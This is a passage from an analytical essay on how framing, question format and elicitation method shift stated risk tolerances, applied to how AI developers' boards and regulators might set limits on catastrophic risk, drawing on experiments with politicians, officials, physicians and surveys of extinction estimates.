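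In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the disease problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 1,557 citizens of the same countries, who answered online (*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*). Among the politicians, 41 percent chose the gamble when the options were stated as lives saved and 80 percent when they were stated as deaths, compared with 36 and 71 percent of citizens. The gap was slightly wider for politicians, but there were so few of them that the difference could easily be chance.

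The researchers also varied how accountable participants would feel for their choice. Politicians chose the gamble 60 percent of the time under low accountability and 54 percent under high accountability, a difference that could again be due to chance. The supporting materials do not report whether accountability narrowed the gap between the two wordings, so it is unclear whether it protects against framing.

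In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a modified version of the problem to 440 local politicians in the United States. The wording again changed their choices. Reminding them that voters would hold them to account made them take more risk, but only if they wanted to run again. Making a company's executives more accountable might also change their tolerance for risk.

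Other studies suggest that politicians are somewhat more consistent than the public. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?*, tested Dutch members of parliament with hypothetical political scenarios and with well-known decision problems that had real rewards. The politicians departed from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, but less than other people did. Vis and Stolwijk, in *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, add that these politicians were less prone than students to overweight very small probabilities. That could matter for AI catastrophe, where the probabilities are often small. Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007), in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, also found framing effects among elected politicians, although an earlier version of the paper described the politicians as more rational than students.

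A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 experimental effects measured in both political elites and ordinary people, and found that only 19 differed significantly. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, point out that most of the experiments had little effect on either group, so they were unlikely to reveal a difference. But the two groups were more alike on well-established psychological biases. After Guntermann and Lenz removed unsuitable cases and pooled similar ones, 5 of the 24 effects involving such biases differed between elites and the public, compared with 27 of the other 66.

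Unelected officials are probably more like the people who write risk assessments at AI companies. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) reports a survey of staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development that overlapped with the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The survey described a disease expected to infect 12,000 people and asked which of two treatments, one of them a gamble, the health authorities should use. Of the 1,314 officials who saw the outcomes described as lives saved, 22 percent chose the gamble, compared with 65 percent of the 1,277 who saw them described as deaths.

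| Group | Chose the gamble, lives saved | Chose the gamble, deaths | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 28% | 78% | 50 |
| Citizens of Belgium, Canada and Israel | 36% | 71% | 35 |
| Members of parliament in those countries | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| Development officials | 22% | 65% | 43 |

Neither seniority, a degree in economics nor a job in health predicted which treatment the officials chose. This is only limited evidence about whether expertise makes people less sensitive to wording, because health specialists could be less sensitive and still choose the gamble as often overall as their colleagues. But the gap between the two wordings was nearly as wide in this large group of professionals, many of whom used evidence of this kind in their work, as it was among the students.

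Banuri and colleagues also tested whether discussion reduces the effect of wording. At a staff retreat, 81 economists from the British department answered alone in the morning, and nearly all of them answered again in pairs in the afternoon. The gap between the two wordings was 17 percentage points when they answered alone and slightly larger after discussion, though the increase was not significant. The sample was small, and each pair discussed only the version its members had already seen. Like a committee that reads a single briefing, they had no reason to notice that another wording might have changed their answers.

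Physicians were among the first experts researchers tested. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and their colleagues (1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery carried a greater risk of early death but offered better long-term survival. All three groups found surgery considerably more attractive when the researchers gave the probability of living instead of the probability of dying. According to Statistics.com's *Puzzle: Surgery or Radiation*, 84 percent of physicians chose surgery when they read that 90 percent of patients survive the first month, and 50 percent chose it when they read that 10 percent die in that month.

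Medical training did not remove the effect, even for a medical question. The physicians were choosing for themselves, however, so the experiment does not show what they would have recommended to a patient. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), which reported the experiment, also found two other effects of presentation besides the wording of the probabilities. People chose surgery more often when the treatments were named than when they were unnamed, and when outcomes were given as life expectancy instead of the chance of surviving to various dates.

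### Whether the two versions mean the same thing

These results show inconsistency only if the two versions of each problem are equivalent, and some psychologists doubt that they are. People often use a number to mean "at least" that number. For example, someone who says they have $20 for a taxi might have $30. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, argues that readers interpret "200 people will be saved" in the same way, so that more than 200 people might be saved under program A and more than 400 might die under program C. On this reading A is better than C, and a person can sensibly prefer A to the gamble and the gamble to C. When Mandel changed the wording to "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the framing effect disappeared.

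Simmons and Nelson, in *"Exactly": The Most Famous Framing Effect Is Robust to Precise Wording* (2013), and Chick, Reyna and Corbin, in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016), made similar changes and still found the framing effect. Loose wording may therefore explain some of the effect in some samples, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

The objection applies more strongly to the study of development officials. The officials read that the disease would infect 12,000 people, but not that it would kill everyone the treatment failed to save. Those given the positive version could assume that some of the people not saved by the treatment would recover, while those given the negative version read that 8,000 would die. Banuri and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and argue that it should have made the gamble more popular in the positive version, which would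 have narrowed the gap. Even so, the two versions were not strictly equivalent, so the politicians' results are better evidence of a pure framing effect.

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can be informative. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can learn something about its history from the phrase. A physician who mentions the 10 percent who die, rather than the 90 percent who live, may be hinting that surgery is a bad idea, and a patient who takes the hint is not being irrational. An AI company's board might reasonably draw a similar inference if its safety team wrote "a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe" rather than "a 99.9 percent chance of no catastrophe".

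But some framing effects are hard to explain in either way. In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, students considered a two-stage game with a 75 percent chance of ending immediately with no prize. Before the game began, they had to choose between $30 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $45 if they reached the second stage. Of 85 students, 74 percent chose the $30. Another 81 students chose directly between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45, the same overall chances as in the two-stage game. Only 42 percent chose the $30. One student in ten would play for real money, and the numbers were hard to read as meaning "at least."

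Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the first group had ignored the opening stage and treated the $30 as certain. They called this the pseudocertainty effect. They also described an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20 to 10 percent. People liked the vaccine more when told that it gave complete protection against one of two equally common strains than when told that it worked in half of all cases.

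A developer could describe its safeguards in either style. Suppose attackers are equally likely to misuse a model through its public interface or by stealing it. A safeguard that stops every attack through the interface halves the total risk, and so does one that stops half the attacks of each kind. If the vaccine result carries over, a board would find the first safeguard more reassuring and might therefore accept a larger remaining risk.

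The dispute over rationality matters less to a board than to psychologists. Directors may be taking hints from the wording, in which case they need to know what the briefing's writers actually think, or they may be responding to the wording alone, in which case their tolerance is unstable. Either way, their decisions will depend less on the choice of words if the briefing gives both the chance of harm and the chance of no harm, and openly states any recommendation.

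### Three ways to describe an AI risk

None of these experiments tested executives, board members or safety staff at AI companies, or the officials who regulate those companies. No published framing experiment appears to have done so, so it is unknown how strongly wording affects their decisions. The closest comparisons are politicians, development officials and physicians, and the results for those groups give little reason to think that decision makers in AI would be unaffected. The following cases apply framing to risk descriptions that a board could plausibly see.

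**Annual and cumulative risk.** A 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year amounts to about 7.2 percent over 75 years, roughly a human lifetime, because the chance of getting through all 75 years safely is 0.999⁷⁵, or about 0.928. A director who accepts the annual figure but is appalled by the lifetime one has given two different answers to the same question. Holding the 75-year risk to 0.1 percent would require an annual limit of about 1 in 75,000.

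A study of seat belts suggests that the way a risk is presented affects how people respond to it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, told some students the chance of dying on a single car trip (about 1 in 3.5 million) and others the chance of dying over 50 years of driving (about 1 in 100). Fewer than 10 percent of the first group said they would wear a seat belt more often as a result, compared with 39 percent of the second.

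People may fail to make the conversion themselves because they tend to consider one decision at a time. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices between bets together, and 73 percent picked a combination that was certain to be worse than another they could have picked. When 86 other students saw the combined outcomes, all of them chose the better combination. A board that approves releases one by one, or renews an annual limit each year, may likewise accept a total risk that it would reject if it saw the sum.

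The annual and cumulative figures are equivalent only if the annual risk stays constant. If it began at 0.1 percent and halved every year, the total would never reach 0.2 percent. If it grew as models became more capable, the total could far exceed 7.2 percent. Two directors who disagree about the lifetime figure may therefore have the same tolerance but different forecasts of *p*.

**Marginal and absolute risk.** In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assesses both marginal and absolute risk. The same limit can give opposite verdicts on the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer will accept an annual risk of 0.1 percent:

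| Situation (invented figures) | Annual risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Other developers only | 0.50% |
| Other developers plus this one | 0.55% |
| All developers with models and practices like this one's | 0.30% |

The developer passes on marginal risk, which is 0.05 percent (0.55 minus 0.50), but fails on absolute risk, which is 0.30 percent, three times the limit. In this example the developer is safer than the rest of the industry, since total risk would fall if everyone copied it. But it would still contribute to a total risk several times what it says it can accept.

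Changing the baseline is partly a substantive choice, because the marginal and absolute figures are different quantities. Description invariance therefore does not require the same answer for both. One director may think that a company is responsible only for the harm it adds, and that stopping would achieve little if others carried on. Another may think that a company should follow only standards that would be safe if everyone followed them. Better wording would not settle this disagreement, because it is about responsibility.

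Framing effects arise when people switch between baselines without noticing or defending the change. "Our model adds 0.05 percent" and "our industry would impose 0.3 percent if it followed our example" can both be true of the same release. A director might approve the release after reading only the first statement but reject it after reading only the second, without ever deciding which one should count. A developer that moves towards a marginal baseline, as Anthropic did in 2026, can keep the same numerical limit while changing what it permits.

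**The risk of proceeding and the losses from delay.** Suppose releasing a model now would speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives over the next year, but carry a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. With these figures, which are also invented, the expected deaths from catastrophe equal the lives saved. A briefing could describe the 1,000 lives as a benefit of release, if it compares release with the present, or as deaths from delay, if it compares delay with a future in which the model is already available.

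Loss aversion makes the second briefing more favourable to release. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the same 1,000 lives count double when they are described as losses. The second briefing also presents waiting as a certain loss and release as a gamble that might avoid it, the same structure that led most people to gamble in the disease problem. The tendency to overweight small probabilities could offset some of this by giving the catastrophe more weight.

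Companies may not choose their reference points with public welfare in mind. Tversky and Kahneman describe a racetrack bettor who has lost $140 and is considering a long shot that could win it all back. If the bettor compares the outcome with what they had that morning, the bet offers a chance to break even, and they are more likely to take it. A developer that has fallen behind its rivals could likewise compare outcomes with its former lead and be more willing to take risks to regain it. Linde and Vis found that votes mattered more than policy in setting politicians' reference points, and market position may plausibly play a similar role for executives.

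Comparing a board's responses to two briefings isolates the effect of framing only if both briefings contain the same facts. If the first briefing left out the downsides of delay, a board that later learns of them has new information and may reasonably accept more risk. It should also ask whether delay would prevent the AI system's benefits or only postpone them, and whether another company would provide them anyway.

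Anthropic's Risk Report relies on such a comparison. It concludes that the company's continued development and deployment pass "a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep Anthropic in a position to do potentially beneficial things. A reader could count those activities as gains from continuing or as losses from stopping. The report's summary does not quantify the risks or the benefits, so an outsider cannot calculate whether the conclusion depends on which description a reader uses.

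## How the method of asking changes the answer

A decision maker can express a tolerance by choosing between two options, naming the highest risk they would accept, or saying how much money would make up for a given risk. Experiments since the early 1970s have shown that these methods often produce conflicting answers, even when people read the same facts each time. This violates procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same preference.

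### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The standard demonstration is preference reversal, in which people rank two options one way under one method of asking and the opposite way under another. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets that were worth nearly the same on average. The "P bet" in each pair offered a high probability of a modest win, and the "$ bet" offered a lower probability of a much larger one. For example:

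- The P bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95.
- The $ bet had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

In their first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They had chosen the P bet about half the time, but they put a higher price on the $ bet in 88 percent of cases. When students had chosen the P bet, they priced the $ bet higher 83 percent of the time. When they had chosen the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 6 percent of the time.

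Carelessness cannot explain why one kind of reversal was about 14 times as common as the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student has one true preference and sometimes misreports it. Even at its closest fit to the data, the model predicted equal numbers of both kinds.

Their explanation is that people use different information in the two tasks. Someone pricing a bet starts with the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point, so they compare the bets feature by feature. In a second experiment with 49 pairs, the size of the possible wins affected only prices, and the size of the possible losses affected only choices.

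In the third experiment, fourteen students received long individual instructions, answered every question three times with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for money. When they chose the P bet, they still priced the $ bet higher 56 percent of the time.

The experimenter then tried to talk eleven of them out of it, if necessary by showing how someone could exploit them. Suppose a student values the $ bet at $6 and the P bet at $4, but would rather play the P bet. The student would pay $6 for the $ bet, swap it for the P bet and sell that for $4. They would then be $2 poorer with neither bet, and the same trades could be repeated. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after seeing this "money pump". The other two refused to change either answer, insisting that both reflected how they felt.

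Many economists doubted that preference reversals would survive proper incentives. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that they were an artefact of the psychologists' methods. They paid some students according to their decisions and gave others a flat fee. Among students who had chosen the P bet, the reversal rate was 56 percent without incentives and 70 percent with them. The overall rate hardly changed because fewer of the students with incentives chose the P bet. *Preference Reversals* (2010) likewise reports that incentives changed aggregate rates little.

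Preference reversals became less common when people bid repeatedly in a market. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) had people price bets either on their own or by bidding against others in an auction. The results were similar in the first round but differed by the fifth, when the auction bids had come much closer to people's choices. Collins and James (2015) also credit this work with reducing reversals, which Grether and Plott's variations had failed to do.

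Plott's hypothesis has some support here, but only where people face the same kind of decision repeatedly and see the results. A board setting a limit on catastrophic risk cannot do this.

A company could show preference reversal when it compares release plans. Suppose one plan gives a few vetted customers access to a model, with modest and nearly certain benefits, and another gives everyone access, with a small chance of enormous benefits. If the results for bets carry over, directors might choose the limited release in a vote but put a higher value on the open one in a cost-benefit analysis. The company's apparent tolerance for risk would then depend on which of the two methods its staff had used.

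### The road-safety problem

Bets for a few dollars are a long way from decisions about lives. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic used a problem much closer to a regulator's work. About 600 people died in traffic accidents in Israel each year, and the transport ministry was considering two programmes:

| Programme | Expected casualties per year | Cost per year |
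|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

When people chose between X and Y, 67 percent picked X. X costs $43 million more and prevents 70 more casualties, so those who picked it were in effect willing to spend about $614,000 to prevent each additional casualty.

In a task called matching, other participants saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who writes that X would be as good as Y if X cost $40 million implies that X is not worth $55 million, and so that they prefer Y. Only 4 percent of the answers implied a preference for X. A ministry following public opinion would therefore have adopted the expensive programme if it had asked people to choose, but rejected it if it had asked them for a matching figure.

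Tversky and his colleagues proposed that the more important attribute, which they called the prominent one, carries more weight in choice than in matching. Most people think lives matter more than money. When choosing between two programmes, they can pick the one that saves more lives, which is easy to do and to defend. In matching, they have to fill in a missing number, which requires deciding how much money a life is worth.

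No published experiment appears to have tested how the prominence effect would change an AI developer's threshold, so the effect can only be inferred. Suppose a board sets its threshold by matching. It considers a model's expected benefits and writes down the probability of catastrophe at which releasing and withholding the model would be equally attractive, say 1 in 1,000. A year later, the board has to choose whether to release an actual model with an estimated risk of 1 in 2,000. If the directors regard safety as the more important attribute, they will give it more weight in this choice than they did when matching, and they may refuse a release that their own threshold allows.

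The prediction reverses if commercial survival seems more important than safety on the day of the decision. The board would then be inclined to approve a model whose risk exceeds its limit, because "we cannot fall behind" is as simple and defensible a reason as "it saves more lives".

How the board wrote the threshold also matters. A safety team drafting a policy might skip the matching and consider only harm, which would probably produce a strict limit. The board might then weigh the benefits for the first time when a finished model was waiting for approval, and become more permissive for that reason rather than because of prominence. An outsider who saw only the threshold and the later decision could not tell whether prominence or the newly considered benefits explained the change.

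### Putting a price on safety

Governments often decide how much risk to allow by putting a money value on safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. Analysts can use it to work out how much benefit would justify a given risk, so if the valuation is unstable, the risk tolerance based on it is unstable too.

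People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students' selling prices for the $ bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth. In the second, students stated the most they would pay to play, and their prices for the $ bets averaged slightly less than the bets were worth. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different students and different bets, but earlier work had led Lichtenstein and Slovic to expect the gap.

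For catastrophic risks the gap could be far larger. People can pay no more than they own to remove a risk, but they can demand any amount of compensation for accepting one, and may reasonably say that no sum would be enough. Choosing between these questions also involves a judgment about rights. Asking how much the public would pay for a safer AI industry assumes that developers may impose the risk unless someone pays them to stop, while asking how much compensation the public would require assumes that people are entitled to be free of it.

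Answers can also hardly change with the size of the risk. Jane Beattie and colleagues (1998) asked people how much they would pay for improvements in road safety and found that many gave the same or nearly the same amount for reductions in risk of quite different sizes. Suppose someone would pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and also $100 to reduce it by 3 in 100,000. The first answer implies a value of $10 million per statistical life and the second about $3.3 million. An analyst who asked only about the larger reduction would therefore conclude that people value their own safety about a third as much.

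A person who says they would pay $100 for safer roads may be expressing general approval of road safety and naming a sum that seems fitting for a good cause. A director who says that a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is "about right" could likewise be expressing a general attitude toward safety, and might have said the same about 1 in 100,000.

People's valuations also depend on whether they see options together or one at a time. In a 1996 study, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was in perfect condition, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only the larger one offered $20, while those who saw only the smaller one offered $24. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot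 until they have another dictionary to compare it with, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students described the same experience with the $ bet. When he saw it alone, his assessment "changed because it wasn't being compared with something". A probability such as 1 in 10,000 is also hard to judge by itself, so a board reviewing one model at a time may be swayed by whatever is easiest to evaluate, such as a launch date or a vivid test result. If the board saw the same model beside a safer version that would be ready in three months, it might give the probability much more weight.

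### Deriving a tolerance from trade-offs

Instead of asking for a tolerance directly, an analyst can calculate one from what people would gain and lose. Let *W₀* be human welfare without advanced AI and *W₁* be welfare with it if all goes well, and let extinction count as zero. Going ahead with an extinction risk of *p* is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*W₁* is greater than *W₀*. The highest acceptable probability is therefore

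*t = 1 − W₀/W₁*

If advanced AI would raise welfare by a quarter, *W₀/W₁* is 0.8 and the tolerance is 20 percent. The hard part is estimating the welfare gain.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an economist's model of growth against existential risk, measures welfare by the utility people get from consumption, *c*:

*u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)*, or *ū + log c* when *γ* = 1

The parameter *γ* sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no ceiling. When *γ* is above 1, utility cannot exceed *ū*, however rich people become. Jones chooses *ū* so that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times an average American's annual consumption of roughly $40,000.

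In the simpler version of the model, society uses AI for *T* years. Consumption grows at rate *g*, and each year carries a probability *δ* of extinction, so expected welfare is proportional to

*e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))*

Another year is worthwhile as long as

*δ · v(c) ≤ g*

Here *v(c)* is the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption. The left side is the expected loss from running AI a little longer, and the right side is the extra growth. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for further consumption, so *v(c)* rises and eventually it is best to stop running AI.

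Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, stressing that the risk figure is made up. Society should then continue until *v(c)* has risen from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility, log *c* must rise by 4, so consumption grows about 55-fold. This takes 40 years and carries a total risk of 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 33 percent. If *γ* is 2, *v(c)* equals 7*c* − 1 (with today's consumption set to 1) and reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher. Society then stops after four and a half years and accepts a total risk of about 4 percent. If *γ* is 3, it accepts about 2 percent.

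These figures depend on the annual risk, so they are not fixed limits to compare with any estimate of risk. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, *g/δ* is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so society should not use the AI at all. Under logarithmic utility, the total risk worth taking therefore falls from a third to zero.

The other version of the model is closer to a release decision. The extinction risk comes once, at the start, and growth of 10 percent a year replaces the usual 2 percent if humanity survives. Jones assumes a mortality rate of 1 percent and discounts the future by another 1 percent a year. When *γ* is 2, welfare is then proportional to

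*7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)*

This gives 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. The tolerance is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Jones also considers an AI that delivers infinite consumption immediately and one that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years:

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
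| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth barely raises the tolerance when *γ* is 2 or 3, because utility is already close to its ceiling. Longer lives raise it a great deal, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones finds that caring more about the future, which means using a lower discount rate, can raise or lower the tolerance. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 3, a lower discount rate reduces the tolerance from 2.6 to 0.9 percent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 27 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate.

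Deriving a tolerance this way, rather than asking for one, lets two directors who disagree about whether 1 or 10 percent is acceptable find out whether they differ over the medical benefits, the value of future people or the value of extra consumption. Evidence can help answer some of these questions.

But the calculation shifts much of the instability to the choice of *γ*. Going from nearly logarithmic utility to a *γ* of 3 cuts the tolerance from 35 to 1.9 percent. Few people could say what their own *γ* is, so an analyst would have to infer it from their decisions about money or risk. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that researchers should distrust utility functions inferred from prices or choices, because the result is likely to change with the method of asking. A board that rejected a directly stated tolerance as unreliable could therefore end up relying on a *γ* that is unreliable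 for the same reason.

The tolerance also depends on the value placed on life, which is subject to the problems of pricing safety. If a year of life were worth three times annual consumption instead of six, the tolerance with *γ* at 2 and 10 percent growth would rise from 4.9 to 8.7 percent. If it were worth twelve times, the tolerance would fall to 2.6 percent. These are twofold changes in the valuation, and the person who gave $100 for both reductions in road risk had implied valuations that differed threefold.

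Jones also assumes that a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones notes that this view could lead to stricter limits.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reverses the trade-off by calculating how much consumption a social planner would give up to avoid a risk of extinction. In some versions of its growth model, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid small risks. This sounds far more cautious than Jones's planner with logarithmic utility, who accepts a one in three chance of extinction. The models differ in several ways, but the same values could lead to both results. A planner could give up a lot of consumption to avoid a small risk that brings no benefit and still take a large risk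 for a 55-fold rise in living standards. Either answer alone would mislead a reader about how cautious the planner was.

### Surveys of acceptable AI risk

Most surveys about AI catastrophe ask people how likely it is, not how much risk they would accept. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, for example, two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI developed without proper safeguards was likely to cause significant harm to humanity.

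A 2025 survey of 933 Australians came closer to asking for a tolerance, and did so in several ways. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports these results:

| Topic of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety standard for AI, compared with commercial aviation | 94% expect AI to be at least as safe |
| A 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would not accept it |
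| A 10-year delay to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |

Noetel puts the risk of death in commercial aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight. At that rate, someone who took two flights a year for 75 years would face a total risk of about 1 in 200,000. A 1 percent risk is 2,000 times higher, yet only half of the sample refused it. If 94 percent wanted aviation-level safety, at least 44 percent must have wanted it without refusing the 1 percent risk.

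These respondents may have been consistent, because people's tolerance for a risk can reasonably depend on what they get in return. The gamble question offered enormous benefits, while the aviation question, as Noetel describes it, offered none. Some respondents may also have taken "aviation standards" to mean strict inspections and independent investigators rather than any particular probability. But a government could use one result to justify a limit of 1 in 200,000 and the other to argue that half the country might accept 1 in 100, even though both came from the same respondents.

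The question about delay is harder to turn into a risk limit. Someone who supports a 10-year wait prefers a 0.5 percent risk later to a 5 percent risk now, but they might still find 0.5 percent unacceptable, or might have accepted 5 percent if waiting had not been an option. Noetel adds that even a 50-year delay had majority support, which suggests that many respondents cared little about the length of the wait. They could be firmly prioritizing safety, or they could be showing the insensitivity to quantity that Beattie and colleagues found. Only a comparison of several delays and several risk reductions would distinguish the two.

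The survey results also differ greatly from those of Jones's model. Half of the respondents refused a 1 percent risk even in exchange for 20 extra years of life. In the model's main results, the lowest tolerated risk is 1.9 percent with no gain in life expectancy and 26 percent with a large gain. Respondents may doubt that the benefits would arrive, may think it wrong to gamble with everyone's life whatever the benefits, or may find a 1 percent chance of catastrophe alarming. The model leaves out all of these reactions, some of which are legitimate reasons for a stricter limit.

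Experts have rarely given a figure of their own. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He put his own as high as 2 percent. *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats Jones's cutoffs as calculations of this parameter, although Jones's planner accepts the risk for wealth and longer lives rather than knowledge. No published survey appears to have asked AI executives or regulators for an acceptable probability of catastrophe by more than one method, so nobody knows whether their answers would be more consistent across methods than the Australian public's.

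## Why very small probabilities are hard to elicit

A limit of 1 in 10,000 is useful only to people who can distinguish it from 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Most of the evidence on whether people can do this comes from asking them to estimate risks, not to say what risks they would tolerate. But people express both as probabilities, so anything that makes small estimates erratic probably makes small tolerances erratic too.

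### The public's two answers about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events) estimated the chances of various disasters and debated their reasons. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

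The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When they answered in percentages, their median probabilities fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters. Researchers then asked the same group again in a different format. They showed respondents a list of ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then had them fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

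| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The survey can't show what caused the drop, because the format and the examples changed together and the respondents were answering for the second time. Separating the causes would take at least four randomly assigned groups, including one that answered in percentages after seeing the examples and one that filled in "1 in X" without seeing any.

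A further follow-up suggests that the example probabilities affected people's answers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with one of the tournament's organisers, researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list and asked again. Several people chose the lowest number that was left. Karger suggested that they might be very badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, their answer is more a way of saying "very low" than an estimate, and the number they gave depended on which probabilities the researchers listed.

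Percentages can mislead in the other direction, because 15 can look optimistic on a scale from 0 to 100. In Karger's paraphrase, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, then put the probability at about 15 percent.

Experts and superforecasters may be less affected than the public, since many of the experts had thought about these risks for years and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. As of September 2024, however, the institute had not tried the second form of the question on either group, and no later results appear to have been published. Even a much smaller effect would matter. If the change of method lowered the AI experts' figure a hundredfold instead of 600,000-fold, their 3 percent would become 3 in 10,000.

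Forecasters' track records do not show whose estimates to believe either. Many of the tournament's short-run questions have been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk.

### Why the answers move

Changing only the format of a question can greatly change people's estimates. Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor (1983) asked people how deadly various illnesses and accidents were. Some estimated how many people would die out of every 100,000 with the condition, while others estimated how many survived for each one who died. Two more groups answered variants of these questions. When the researchers converted everything to deaths per 100,000 cases, the typical answer for influenza ranged from 6 to 511, depending on the question, while the true figure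 was about 1. People still ranked the conditions in much the same order whichever question they answered.

The examples in the extinction survey could also have acted as anchors, pulling estimates towards them as the social security digits did in the experiment by Ariely and colleagues. In a 1978 study of how people estimate deaths from different causes, Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues told some participants that car accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and others that electrocution killed about 1,000. Those given the electrocution figure gave lower estimates for other causes. As with the format, the anchor changed the estimates much more than the ranking of the causes.

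Asking for a percentage may itself anchor people's answers, because the percentages they see in daily life are mostly between 1 and 99. They tend to hear "1 in a million" about lotteries and freak accidents.

The "1 in X" format can itself make a risk seem larger. Stefania Pighin and colleagues (2011) found that people judged a medical risk to be greater when it was written as "1 in 200" than as an equal ratio such as "5 in 1,000". Miroslav Sirota and colleagues (2014) ran five replications, and three found no significant difference, but pooling all 11 comparisons still showed an effect, with a standardised size of 0.42. If "1 in 1,000" feels too large, someone who wants to express a tiny risk may write a bigger X. But these experiments tested how people react to ratios, not which ratios they choose, and an effect this modest could explain only a small part of the drop in the survey.

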